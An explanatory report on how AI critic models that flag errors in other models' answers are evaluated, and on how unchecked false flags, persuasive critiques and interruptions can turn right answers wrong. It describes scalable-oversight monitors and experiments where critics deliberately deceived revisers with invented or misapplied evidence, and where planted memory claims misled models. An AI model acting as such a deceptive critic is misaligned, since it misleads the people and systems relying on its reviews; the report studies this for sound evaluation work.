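# Evaluating AI critique models whose flags are never checked against ground truth

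## Critic models and why their flags go unchecked

A critic model is a language model that reads a question and another model's answer and comments on what is wrong with the answer. Software companies use critics to review code, mathematicians use them to check proofs, and researchers use them to help people judge texts that would take too long to check by hand. A flag is a critic's claim that a particular part of an answer needs revision. The reviser is the person or model that changes the answer after reading the flags.

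Critic models sometimes flag a part of an answer that has no real fault, and acting on a false flag can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A reliable check could catch the false flag before the answer is revised, and feedback that has passed such a check counts as verified. In practice, the reviser often acts on a flag before anyone has tested it.

### One function, two flags

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced OpenAI's code critic CriticGPT, gives a short example. The task was to write a Python function that opens only files inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function used `startswith` to check whether the file's absolute path began with `/safedir`, so it would also open `/safedir_old/passwords.txt`. CriticGPT flagged the line, mentioned similarly named directories and symbolic links (entries inside a directory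 that lead somewhere else), and recommended `commonpath` or something more robust.

In a second flag, invented here for illustration, the critic writes that a caller can escape with `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, because two dots mean "go up one directory", and that the function should therefore reject every path containing two dots. The flag sounds expert and describes a famous attack, but it is false. Python's usual conversion to an absolute path already resolves the dots, so the path becomes `/etc/passwd` and the function refuses it. A reviser who follows both comments closes the real hole but also makes the function reject `/safedir/2025/../2026/plan.txt`, a legitimate file that it used to open. The second comment would have caused the same defect in a function that had no hole.

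Many systems write an answer, then critique and revise it several times. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a long version of this loop for olympiad proofs. A model writes a proof and tries to improve it. The same model, given a different prompt, then acts as a verifier and writes a bug report that sorts issues into critical errors and gaps in justification. An optional step reviews the report and deletes issues that were flagged wrongly. The model corrects the proof, and the verifier writes a new report. The pipeline accepts a proof only after it passes the verifier five times.

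### Verdict, flag and revision direction

"Critique" covers several kinds of output that are easily confused. A verdict is a judgment on the whole answer, such as "this function is wrong" or "this proof has an 80% chance of failing". A flag identifies a part of the answer and describes what is wrong with it. A revision direction is an instruction to the reviser, such as to check a boundary case or raise a number, that doesn't give the right answer.

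A critic's verdict can be correct even when its flag is false. If the critic of the file function had raised only the false flag about the two dots, its verdict that the function was wrong would still have been correct, by luck. A good flag can also come with a weak suggestion. `commonpath` compares paths as text and does not follow symbolic links, so a reviser who only switches to `commonpath` fixes half of what CriticGPT flagged.

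*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022), an OpenAI study, trained models on four separate tasks, which were judging whether an answer has flaws, writing a critique, judging whether a critique is valid and helpful, and revising the answer using the critique. It then compared how well a model could tell better answers from worse ones with how well it could name a flaw. On summaries and a logic puzzle, the models were better at detecting that something was wrong than at saying what. On addition and reading-comprehension questions, the reverse was true. A model's score for judging answers is therefore poor evidence about its flags, and the size of the gap depends on the task.

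Later systems often produce only one of the outputs. Huang and Yang's prompt forbids the verifier from correcting the errors it reports, so it produces only flags with explanations. Other critics give only a probability of failure. The meaning of a critic's reported accuracy therefore depends on which output was scored.

### What counts as ground truth

Ground truth is whatever settles, independently of the critic's opinion, whether an answer or a flag about it is right. It usually comes from an answer key that lists the correct final answers, from running the code, typically against tests, or from a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. The best-known proof checker is Lean, introduced in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean spares mathematicians much repeated checking by hand. Where none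 of these checks applies, an expert reads the work.

An answer key can show that the final answer to a problem should be 5, but not whether the error is in the third line, where a critic flagged it. Researchers usually test flags indirectly, by planting a known error or by looking at what happens to the answer after revision. On their simplest tasks, Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem by writing programs that could check critiques as well as answers. A critique of a sum, for example, had to name a wrong digit and its correct value.

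The checks can also be wrong. A proof checker confirms that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the intended one. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that translates research mathematics into Lean and uses a separate component to translate the code back into ordinary language and compare it with the original. Benchmarks for agents that operate a computer have looser checks. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared the automatic graders of three such benchmarks with a more careful verifier and found false positive rates above 20%, meaning the graders passed many runs that the careful verifier counted as failures. Human labels were sometimes wrong too. Of 30 runs that annotators had marked as successes, 8 were failures under the paper's own guidelines. In the rest of this report, "ground truth" means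 the best check available, which is sometimes only fairly good.

### Why nobody checks

Often there is no answer key to check a flag against. *Veritas* (2026) notes that most tasks collected from real use come without any verifier, and presents a system that writes verifiers automatically. These verifiers err mainly by rejecting correct work, which is the same error a critic makes when it raises a false flag. The problem is worse at the frontier, where *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "post-comprehension regime" in which a model may propose a reference answer but people cannot practically verify it.

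Cost is the next obstacle. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues took a median of about fifty minutes to write a critique of a single example. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's automatic code reviewer, which by October 2025 handled more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. They put the value of showing a flag to a developer as

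$$pS - V - (1-p)D$$

where $p$ is the probability that the flag is right, $S$ the cost that a true flag saves, $V$ the cost of checking the flag, and $D$ the damage that a false one does. The formula assumes that a person will do the checking. Take the person out and the middle term disappears, which makes the critic look cheaper, but the last term grows, because nothing now stands between a false flag and the code.

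Developers' responses in the field give only a rough idea of how often the flags are right. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments, but a developer can ignore a correct flag or act on a false one. They also often made the changes with the help of Codex, the coding model that does the reviewing. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. They measured the reviewer against problems that people had already found, so they could not tell from this test whether new findings produced with extra computing time were correct.

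Checking a flag can take less work than solving the task, though, and this is the best reason to think the problem is tractable. Marro and colleagues contrast certifying a 50-page proof with deciding whether one step follows from the previous one, once someone has alleged that it doesn't. The second job is small when the flag comes with a witness, which is evidence, such as a counterexample or a failing test, that a person can check without solving the whole task. Both flags in the file example come with one. When tested, the function opens `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` but refuses to open `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, so a person could have identified the false flag in under ten seconds. But many flags have no witness. "This step needs more justification" is a common complaint about proofs, and Huang and Yang remark that such minor gaps may not even be well defined.

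The critic may also be weaker than the model it reviews. A company might use a small model because it is cheap, or because the company trusts it more. Such a critic cannot reliably check its own flags on problems it could not solve. The stronger model could sort the correct flags from the incorrect ones, but then the decision would rest with the model whose errors the critic is meant to catch.

Builders also skip the check because the loop seems to work without it. Huang and Yang's pipeline solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three models, far above what those models achieved by picking the best of 32 attempts. Huang and Yang never measured the verifier's accuracy. They judged from experience that it seldom missed critical errors and sometimes reported gaps that no mathematician would call gaps, and they argued that repetition makes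 the system robust to such mistakes. Repetition does help when the mistakes vary from one round to the next, but a critic can also make the same mistake every time. *ProofCouncil* (2026), on an agent for open mathematical problems, reports that the critic rejected one solution at every stage, though human referees then judged it correct up to minor revisions. The referees also rejected a solution to another problem that a critic had accepted, and without their review both mistakes would have gone unnoticed.

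Even when a person reviews a critic's flags, the review may not amount to a check. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in economic theory, treats every finding of the critic as a lead and relies on manual sorting to remove the false ones, but acknowledges that the reliability of that sorting was never measured.

### Scalable oversight and the 2022 study

Critic models came out of scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts how the term's meaning has shifted a little. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues were concerned with making good use of limited human oversight in training; by 2022 Bowman and colleagues had in mind systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research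 Priorities* describes scalable oversight as less capable systems overseeing more capable ones.

Sources disagree somewhat about whether anyone does this outside the laboratory. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there is no known documented case of a frontier company using such protocols in production. But in a talk with the same title as the OpenAI post, Trębacz presents the company's code reviewer as scalable oversight in practice, meaning that people's ability to verify code should grow as fast as AI's ability to write it. Both are probably right, because the code reviewer is an assistant that developers may overrule, which is a much looser arrangement than the formal debate schemes in the research literature.

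Saunders and colleagues ran an early test of the idea with critiques in ordinary language. They worried that models trained on human ratings would learn to produce answers that look good but contain errors people systematically miss. So they trained a model to write critiques and gave these to people looking for flaws in summaries. Each assisted reader saw eight critiques and could adopt, edit or ignore them. The summaries came from a model, from people writing honestly, and from people who had deliberately planted a subtle flaw.

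Assisted readers found about 50% more flaws, and they spotted the planted flaw 45% of the time, against 27% for readers without help. Because readers shown eight critiques might start agreeing with bad ones, the researchers asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge every critique the readers submitted. The writers considered 71% valid with assistance and 73% without, practically no difference. This is reassuring about the critic and reader together, but it is much weaker evidence about the critic alone, because the readers could drop its bad critiques before submitting their own.

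The study's researchers forced the model to write a critique even when the answer was perfect, and used separate scores to decide whether to ask for a critique and whether to keep it. A system that copies the forced critique but leaves out the scores will produce false flags. The researchers also warned that a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that the task was not really hard, since people needed only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary.

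### Two positions

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a critic can help a stronger model without solving the task, finding every error or knowing the right answer. They say the critic only has to give a direction that does not mislead, such as "a condition is missing", and the stronger model will use its own knowledge to do the rest. They call this weak-critic strong oversight. If they are right, leaving individual flags unchecked may be tolerable, since even a vague critic would be useful.

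In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to watch software agents at work and predict failure. Given one failing run and one successful run, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. They then let it interrupt the agents, either by undoing the last action or by adding a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38%, while another's barely moved. These results suggest that an unchecked critic can do more harm than good, even if it looks accurate.

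The experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. Vasudev and colleagues' critic gave a verdict in the middle of a task without locating the fault, whereas Jin and colleagues' critic commented in words on finished answers. A defender of critics could fairly say that a verdict with no explanation is the worst kind of feedback. But the hopeful position depends heavily on the condition that a critique "does not mislead". Jin and colleagues found that misleading critiques can leave a model worse off than no critique. When they used critiques for training, they kept only those that led to a correct revised answer, which requires a way to check answers that the user of an unchecked critic doesn't have.

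A critic's effect also depends heavily on how good the first answers are. *ReCrit* (2026), a study of how models respond to criticism on science questions, points out that changing an answer helps if it was wrong and harms if it was right. Vasudev and colleagues found that the critic that had severely hurt the question-answering agent's performance did no harm in a simulated household where the agents failed more than 80% of the time, and it raised one agent's success rate by 2.8 points.

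## How a bad flag damages an answer

A false flag, like the one about the two dots in the file example, harms an answer only when a reviser acts on it. Critics also make other kinds of mistakes. Some revisers ignore a flag, some try to act on it and fail, and some change far more than it called for.

### What can be wrong with a flag

The complaint about the two dots described an issue that did not exist, but a critic can also attribute a real issue to the wrong line. Suppose it correctly reports that the function opens `/safedir_old/passwords.txt`, but attributes this to the line that converts the path to absolute form instead of the `startswith` comparison. A reviser who deletes the conversion leaves the old hole open and creates a new one. The path `/safedir/../etc/passwd` now passes the comparison because it begins with the right characters and nothing resolves the dots first.

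A flag can also identify the right issue in the right place but suggest the wrong fix. If a loop runs one step too far and the critic asks for one more step, a reviser that follows the flag doubles the error. Trivial flags, such as a request for a clearer variable name, have no bearing on whether the answer is right, though a reviser can still break something while addressing them. Finally, a critic can miss a fault, which leaves the answer no worse unless somebody takes the absence of a flag as approval.

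*CRITIC-R1* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic whose output separates most of these errors. The critic reviews systems that answer questions from documents they retrieve. Each critique has a verdict, a location (such as the third retrieved document), a reason and a suggested fix. Training penalises advice to "search again" as trivial if it doesn't name the missing evidence.

Xiao and colleagues describe the untrained critic as over-aggressive. Without a critic, the system answered 48.6% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, and 51.6% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Revising answers with the untrained critic's feedback lowered these figures to 46.8% and 48.4%.

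The training penalised a false alarm about three times as heavily as a missed fault, using labels from a stronger model that saw the reference answers. Averaged over five sets of questions, false alarms fell from 12.9% to 4.6%, but the share of wrong answers that the critic caught also fell, from 33.1% to 17.7%. Accuracy after revision still rose, to 50.6% on HotpotQA and 57.5% on Natural Questions. Caution explained only part of this gain. A version trained mainly to be cautious made almost no harmful or useful edits on HotpotQA, and most of the corrections came after a second stage of training that rewarded the critic for locating faults, explaining them and proposing fixes well.

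### Directions that a program can check

Wrong directions are hard to count in most tasks because nobody has recorded which way the answer should move. *ColorRef* (Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a colour-guessing game. The reviser guesses a colour from a description such as "faded old rose", and the critic, which has the target colour, sends corrections such as "make it darker and more green". Both colours have coordinates, so a program can compute the right directions exactly.

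In one experiment, the program gave the right directions to Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight language model. The model only had to restate them in a short, natural message. Of 120 messages, 81 matched the directions supplied, 17 did not, and an automatic audit could not determine whether the other 22 did. A mismatch could be a reversed, added or dropped direction. When the prompt included four worked examples, all 120 messages matched.

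Phrasing caused some of the difficulty. "Your guess is darker than the target color" correctly calls for a lighter colour, but a hasty reader could easily think it calls for a darker one. The revised colours moved in the intended directions 65% of the time after the model's own free-form messages, compared with 87% after the program's plain instructions. They also ended up slightly further from the target on average, though with so few cases this could be chance. This critic already had the right directions, and one that must also work them out has more opportunities to go wrong.

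### Obeying too well

The same game shows how a reviser can do damage by following a correct flag. Let $v$ be the correction that a colour still needs and $u$ the change that the reviser makes. The squared distance to the target then changes by

$$\|v-u\|^2-\|v\|^2=\|u\|^2-2\,v\cdot u$$

If the direction is exactly right, a revision helps only if the step is less than twice the correct length. When the instruction was "much more red", Qwen3-14B typically moved the colour by about 76 units. A move of that size would take a colour that needed 24 more units of red 52 units past the target, more than twice as far away as it started.

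Qwen3-14B moved its colour guess in the requested direction about 99% of the time. But when a fixed rule chose between "a little", "somewhat" and "much", the average error was 12.4 units, no better than the 11.9 units with no word of degree. Loyola and colleagues then measured how far each phrase moved the guess and chose phrases accordingly, which cut the error to 6.9. In their most striking case, "dull toy red", the starting guess was only 2.4 units from the target, and a valid correction increased the error by 28 to 47 units, depending on the format in which the model wrote the colour.

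The equivalent in code or prose is a reviser that changes much more than the error, such as rewriting a whole function to fix one line. The colour game can't show how often that happens, but it shows that a true flag doesn't guarantee a better answer, and that revision can do the most damage to answers that are nearly right.

### Correct warnings that change nothing

Revisers also make the opposite error and leave a wrong answer unchanged. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, measured what happens between a warning and the next answer. They gave 4,181 competition mathematics problems to two arrangements of the same model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. In the pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer either approves the answer or sends it back with a diagnosis. In the group discussion, three copies of the model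 share one candidate answer, comment on it, and must all approve it before submission. Each arrangement could submit up to three answers per problem.

| | Pipeline with a reviewer | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that concern a wrong answer (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answers that draw a warning (recall) | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Correct warnings followed by a changed answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
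| Correct warnings that lead to a right answer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers that survive a false warning | 92.1% | 70.8% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline had the more precise reviewer but solved fewer problems. In one run, the reviewer wrote out a corrected answer, and the pipeline still submitted the old one.

Yang and colleagues also tracked what happened to the wrong first answers. The pipeline corrected 11.0% of them, left 48.8% unchanged, and changed 40.2% to another wrong answer. The group corrected 25.7%, left 26.2% unchanged, and tried and failed to correct 48.1%. Unchanged answers and failed attempts need different remedies. An unchanged answer suggests a problem with how the flag reaches the reviser, whereas a failed attempt suggests a poor flag or a problem too hard for the model.

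"Neglect" is too harsh for some of these cases. The formula counts every wrong first answer that stayed the same, including those the reviewer never flagged. The pipeline's reviewer missed about a quarter of the wrong answers, so up to half of the apparent neglect may be faults the reviewer missed.

"Correct" warnings have a similar problem, because Yang and colleagues counted a warning as correct whenever the answer was wrong, whatever fault the reviewer had described. Their precision therefore measures how often the answers that drew warnings were wrong, and does not show whether the flags were true. An executor may have been right to ignore a "correct" warning, and some of the failed attempts may have faithfully followed a bad flag.

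Two changes to the pipeline gave mixed results. The first required the executor to begin by acknowledging the reviewer's comment. The executor did so, but it changed its answer even less often, after 17.5% of correct warnings, and the share of problems solved fell to 82.5%. The second put the reviewer's advice directly into the executor's working context. That pipeline solved 86.3% of the problems, slightly more than the original, but the executor changed its answer after only 22.7% of correct warnings, so acting on warnings more often can't explain the improvement.

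A smaller test of Google's Gemma 3 27B on 835 problems gives another reason not to treat uptake as a goal in itself. The group again responded to more of the correct warnings than the pipeline did (74.2% against 9.2%), but it solved fewer problems (58.7% against 65.6%). A single Gemma model with several attempts and no reviewer solved 60.5%.

A model may ignore a correct warning partly because of where the warning appears to come from. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit it. They then repeated the test with an added word-for-word copy of the claim, labelled as a user message, a tool output, or an entry in the system's memory. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it 87% of the time when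 it also appeared as a memory entry. At least one of the outside labels made a significant difference in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each.

The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the planted error, and the labels did little to improve final accuracy. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about flags, because it varied the source of a wrong claim, not the source of a critique. Still, it shows that models respond differently to the same words depending on where the words seem to come from. A pipeline's designer decides where they seem to come from, often without much thought.

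### Wrong critiques that change right answers

In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave revisers bad critiques. They told the revisers to weigh the feedback critically and revise only when warranted, which is more protection than many real systems have. The emptiest critiques only expressed doubt about the answer, so they were close to placebo critiques, which have the form of a critique but no relevant content. Even these lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, from 96.5% to 76.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When the critic could invent studies and statistics, accuracy fell to 54.6%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, fell only from 97.6% to 95.4%.

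A careful reviser could at least look up an invented study and fail to find it. For their benchmark WAFER-QA, Ming and colleagues instead wanted critiques with real evidence. They had a model with web access search for support for an answer other than the one in the key. They ran it three times on each question and kept the question only if every run found plausible evidence. This left 1,282 questions, 574 of which come with a passage that contains the answer. After one such critique, the accuracy of most models fell by more than 50%, with o4-mini again the exception. The critiques did little to correct answers that were wrong to begin with, with recovery rates ranging from 7.5% to 20.6%.

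A flag can come with genuine evidence that doesn't support it. One question asks which product can be made with petroleum as a raw material, and the answer key gives plastic soda bottles. The critique supports aluminium cans instead, citing a refinery that turns crude oil into calcined coke, which aluminium smelters need. A reviser that checks the citation will find nothing wrong with it. The weak point is the step from "petroleum plays a part in making this" to "petroleum is the raw material for this", which checking the source won't expose.

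The example also shows a weakness of the benchmark. Aluminium cans are a plausible answer, and the selection method favours questions that have a second defensible answer. Some of the models counted as abandoning a right answer may have moved from one reasonable reading to another. But the drops were similarly large on questions with an accompanying passage, where this explanation is weaker. And when the prompt explicitly allowed several answers or an admission of ambiguity, no model took that option in more than 27% of cases.

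A more capable critic did more damage. Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 95.3% to 68.0% when it criticised its own answers with invented evidence, and to 60.4% when the stronger GPT-4.1 was the critic. The gap between the two critics almost vanished when they used conversational pressure instead of scholarly argument, so the extra damage seems to come from better-made arguments. Although these critics were trying to mislead, an ordinary critic that is sincerely mistaken can also write a fluent, well-sourced argument, and the reviser sees only the argument.

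### The verdict or the argument?

Except for the emptiest ones, which contained no argument, Ming and colleagues' critiques both argued against the answer and indicated that it was wrong. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, separated these two elements. The models in their study had to judge whether a described situation supports a claim about cause and effect. A critic, GPT-4o, read the question and the model's reasoning without seeing the right answer, and pointed out gaps such as an overlooked common cause. Some versions of the prompt also stated that the model's earlier answer was incorrect. Chang and Geng tried each version on about 49 right answers from each of two models and counted how many became wrong, which they call false flips.

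| Feedback on a right answer | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 6.1% | 0% |
| "You were wrong", with no critique | 30.6% | 30.0% |
| Causal critique alone | 0% | 0% |
| Critique without causal terms, alone | 0% | 0% |
| Causal critique and "you were wrong" | 10.2% | 27.1% |
| Benchmark's own critique and "you were wrong" | 6.1% | 14.3% |

The statement "you were wrong" caused the flips, and the critiques caused none without it. For GPT-4 Turbo, a critique seems to have weakened the statement's effect, perhaps because the critique gave the model something specific to check.

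The samples are small, and zero flips in 49 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Another false-flip test in the same paper used only 20 right answers per model. In that test, "Are you sure?" flipped 20% of GPT-5.2's right answers, compared with none in the larger test. The smaller test also lists flip rates of 0.5% and 8% for critiques, which are impossible with 20 answers, since one flip would be 5%. GPT-5.2 failed 3.7% of the scenarios in February 2026 and about 99% in April, possibly because the model behind the interface had changed. The figures for GPT-4 Turbo are more trustworthy, but it is a much older model.

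The content of a critique can also do harm. Chang and Geng's critic pointed out gaps in reasoning and was not meant to defend a wrong answer. Ming and colleagues used critics that were meant to undermine the answer, and for GPT-4o the invented evidence roughly doubled the loss caused by an expression of doubt alone. The two results are consistent if a verdict pushes a model to change its answer and a misleading argument supplies a wrong answer to replace it.

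A designer could leave the verdict out of the feedback, but the model may then correct fewer of its mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 55.9% of its wrong answers after a causal critique alone, and 84.7% when the prompt also stated that it had been wrong. The same statement also makes models abandon right answers, and without a check nobody knows whether the answer being critiqued is right or wrong.

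### Why precision and persuasion have such different effects

Precision describes only the warnings a critic raises, not the faults it misses, the quality of its advice, or whether the reviser does anything in response. By Yang and colleagues' figures, about 86 of every 100 warnings in the pipeline concerned wrong answers, and roughly 4 of those answers were repaired. The other 14 warnings concerned right answers, and about 1 of those answers was lost, so the precise reviewer did little harm but also little good. In the group discussion, 100 warnings repaired about 18 wrong answers and spoiled about 10 right ones. The group repaired more answers than it spoiled only because most of its warnings concerned wrong answers. If half of them had concerned right answers, the repairs and losses would have roughly cancelled out.

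A more persuasive critique makes the reviser respond more strongly to every flag, true or false. That helps when most flags are true and the reviser can fix the errors, but it hurts when most first answers are already right. Giving the reviser more chances to revise can have a similar effect. When Yang and colleagues added rounds of internal review to the pipeline, it solved slightly more problems (86.3%), but it failed to keep 18% of the correct answers that were falsely flagged, up from 8%.

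A reviser that could tell true flags from false ones would avoid this trade-off, and o4-mini's results suggest that models trained to reason are better at it. But a prompt can weaken this ability. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 72B adopted a wrong claim from the system's memory in only 3.3% of cases, but in 70% after they added a single instruction to treat the memory as true and not verify it. A prompt that tells the reviser to implement all of the critic's feedback is similar to that instruction.

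## Measuring the harm a critic does

A team deciding whether to let a critic's flags change answers needs to know how good the flags are and what happens to the answers.

### Scoring the flags

The false-flag rate is the share of a critic's flags that point to a faultless part of an answer. It is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, which is the share of faultless parts that the critic flags. A critic that reviews 1,000 sound lines of code and flags two of them has a false-positive rate of 0.2% and a false-flag rate of 100%.

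*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of detecting wrong values in language models' answers about chemistry. One detector flagged a value when the model's repeated attempts disagreed. It flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's figures for formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), including 94% of the correct ones. Only 28% of the flags were right (a false-flag rate of 72%). The 28% reflects no skill, because when a detector flags right and wrong values equally often, the share of its flags that are right equals the share of values that are wrong.

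The false-flag rate also depends on the ground truth. Polat and colleagues checked band gaps, an electronic property of materials, against a database of calculated values. Of the checker's 116 flags, 107 were on correct experimental values. The calculation method underestimates experimental band gaps by 1 to 2 electronvolts, so the checker flagged a difference between two methods as an error.

Location accuracy is the share of true flags that identify the right place. To measure it, somebody has to record where the fault is and decide how close a flag must come. The same flags can look good or mediocre depending on that rule. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested pointers that show a model where to look for a mistake in an answer about company finances. For numerical mistakes, the pointers overlapped the relevant calculation in 68.9% of cases but covered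 all the numbers it needed in only 51.7%. A cruder pointer to the sentence containing the answer scored 41.6% and 27.4% on the same two measures.

Direction accuracy is the share of true flags that suggest revising the answer towards a correct one. In the colour-guessing game, a program could compute the right direction, but elsewhere judging it usually requires someone who knows a correct answer. Location accuracy and direction accuracy should both exclude false flags, because a fault that doesn't exist has no correct location or revision.

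### Scoring the answers

Measuring the effect on answers requires scoring each answer by the same rule before and after revision. Every answer then falls into one of four groups.

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Right before revision | Kept | Harmed |
| Wrong before revision | Recovered | Still wrong |

The harm rate $d$ is the share of initially right answers that are wrong after revision, and the recovery rate $r$ is the share of initially wrong answers that are right after revision:

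$$d=\frac{\text{harmed}}{\text{kept}+\text{harmed}}\qquad r=\frac{\text{recovered}}{\text{recovered}+\text{still wrong}}$$

If $p$ is the share of first answers that are wrong, revision changes accuracy by

$$p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

Papers also call the harm rate the disruption, damage or corruption rate, and some divide by all questions instead of only those the model first answered correctly. In *ReCrit*, 6.98% of Qwen3-Max's answers to biology questions went from right to wrong after criticism. The paper's introduction describes this as a share of the right answers, but its results table shows that it is a share of all questions. Qwen3-Max first answered only 51.16% of them correctly, so its harm rate was 13.6%, nearly twice the stated figure.

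Polat and colleagues give a formula that relates a critic's flags to the accuracy of the revised answers. If the reviser changes only flagged answers, the harm rate is the share of right answers that the critic flags, multiplied by the share of those that the reviser makes wrong. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the critic flags, multiplied by the share of those that the reviser repairs. In their main test, on molecular formulas, 22% of the first answers were wrong, the checker caught 82% of these, and the model repaired 97% of the errors caught. The formula predicts that 4.5% of answers will be wrong after revision, and 4% were. The repair share was high because the checker supplied the correct formula from a database, which an ordinary critic can't do.

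### The break-even failure rate

Revision raises accuracy when the gains exceed the losses, that is, when $p\,r>(1-p)\,d$. Moving the terms with $p$ to one side gives $p\,(r+d)>d$, and therefore

$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate. If the share of first answers that are wrong is below this rate, revision loses more correct answers than it gains.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the recovery rate is 40% and the harm rate is 5%. Revision repairs 40 of the 100 wrong answers and spoils 45 of the 900 right ones, for a net loss of five. The loss occurs because right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, while the reviser is only eight times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Revision breaks even at a failure rate of 5/(40 + 5), or about 11%, just above the 10% in this example. If 150 answers had been wrong, revision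 at the same rates would have repaired 60 and spoiled about 43.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a case of this base-rate effect. In the study, 29 open-weight models reconsidered their own answers without new information, so each model acted as its own critic and reviser. Two of the results have the same recovery rate.

| | Llama 3.1 8B on school maths | Llama 3.1 70B on reading questions |
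|---|---|---|
| First answers wrong | 82.6% | 10.7% |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Harm rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Break-even failure rate | 35% | 13% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Revision lowered the larger model's accuracy and raised the smaller model's, even though the larger model was much less likely to abandon a right answer. If the smaller model's rates held on a task where it was right 90% of the time before revision, revising would lower its accuracy by almost 14 points.

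Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, expresses the same condition as a ratio. For revision to raise accuracy, the recovery rate must be more than $(1-p)/p$ times the harm rate, where $p$ is the share of first answers that are wrong. That factor is 3 when 75% of first answers are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a harm rate above 1/19, or about 5%, lowers accuracy even if the reviser repairs every wrong answer. A critic that improves one model's answers may therefore do harm when a better model writes the first answers.

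The recovery rate may also fall as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to correct. In its test, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model. A model can often fix a calculation slip when it rechecks its work, but a wrong set-up requires a new approach. But in Zhang's data, a reasoning model that initially got about 80% of the school maths problems right had a recovery rate of 48%, higher than that of the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

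### A good predictor of failure that made agents fail

The critic that interrupted agents in *The Intervention Paradox* (February 2026) had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.94, which means it rated a failing run as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common failure is, the threshold at which the critic interrupts, or how an agent reacts to an interruption. A critic with a perfect ranking could still interrupt half of the successful runs if its threshold were low enough.

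The agent whose success rate fell 26 points, from 64% to 38%, ran on MiniMax-M2.1. The critic's AUROC on that agent's runs was somewhat lower, at 0.90, but an agent called GLM-4.7 lost at most four points on the same questions. The totals alone show that interruptions turned at least 26 of every 64 MiniMax successes into failures, a harm rate of at least 41%. The rate is higher if interruptions also turned some failures into successes.

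Vasudev and colleagues also publish counts of lost and recovered tasks, but these don't fit their main results. The counts give MiniMax a harm rate of 35%, with 62 tasks lost and 61 recovered, which would have left its success rate almost unchanged. The text, however, reports 7.3 lost tasks for each one recovered. The success rates before and after, which the paper lists run by run, are stronger evidence.

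Much of the harm seems to have come from the interruption itself. One agent, built on Qwen3-8B, answered 57% of the questions correctly on its own, 51% with the critic, and 49% when a program interrupted at random about as often as the critic did. All the observed losses came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to give the right answer. An agent asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2* immediately identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic interrupted, then interrupted again when the agent began a search, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The share of MiniMax runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

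The critic's warning gave no reason for its prediction, which might explain the harm. Vasudev and colleagues tested this by replacing the fixed warning with a short explanation that the agent's own model wrote for the situation. The Qwen agent's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57% it reached alone, but MiniMax's fell further, from 36.7% to 24.7%. The test doesn't show how a critic with real evidence would have done, because the explanations came from the same model that was making the mistakes.

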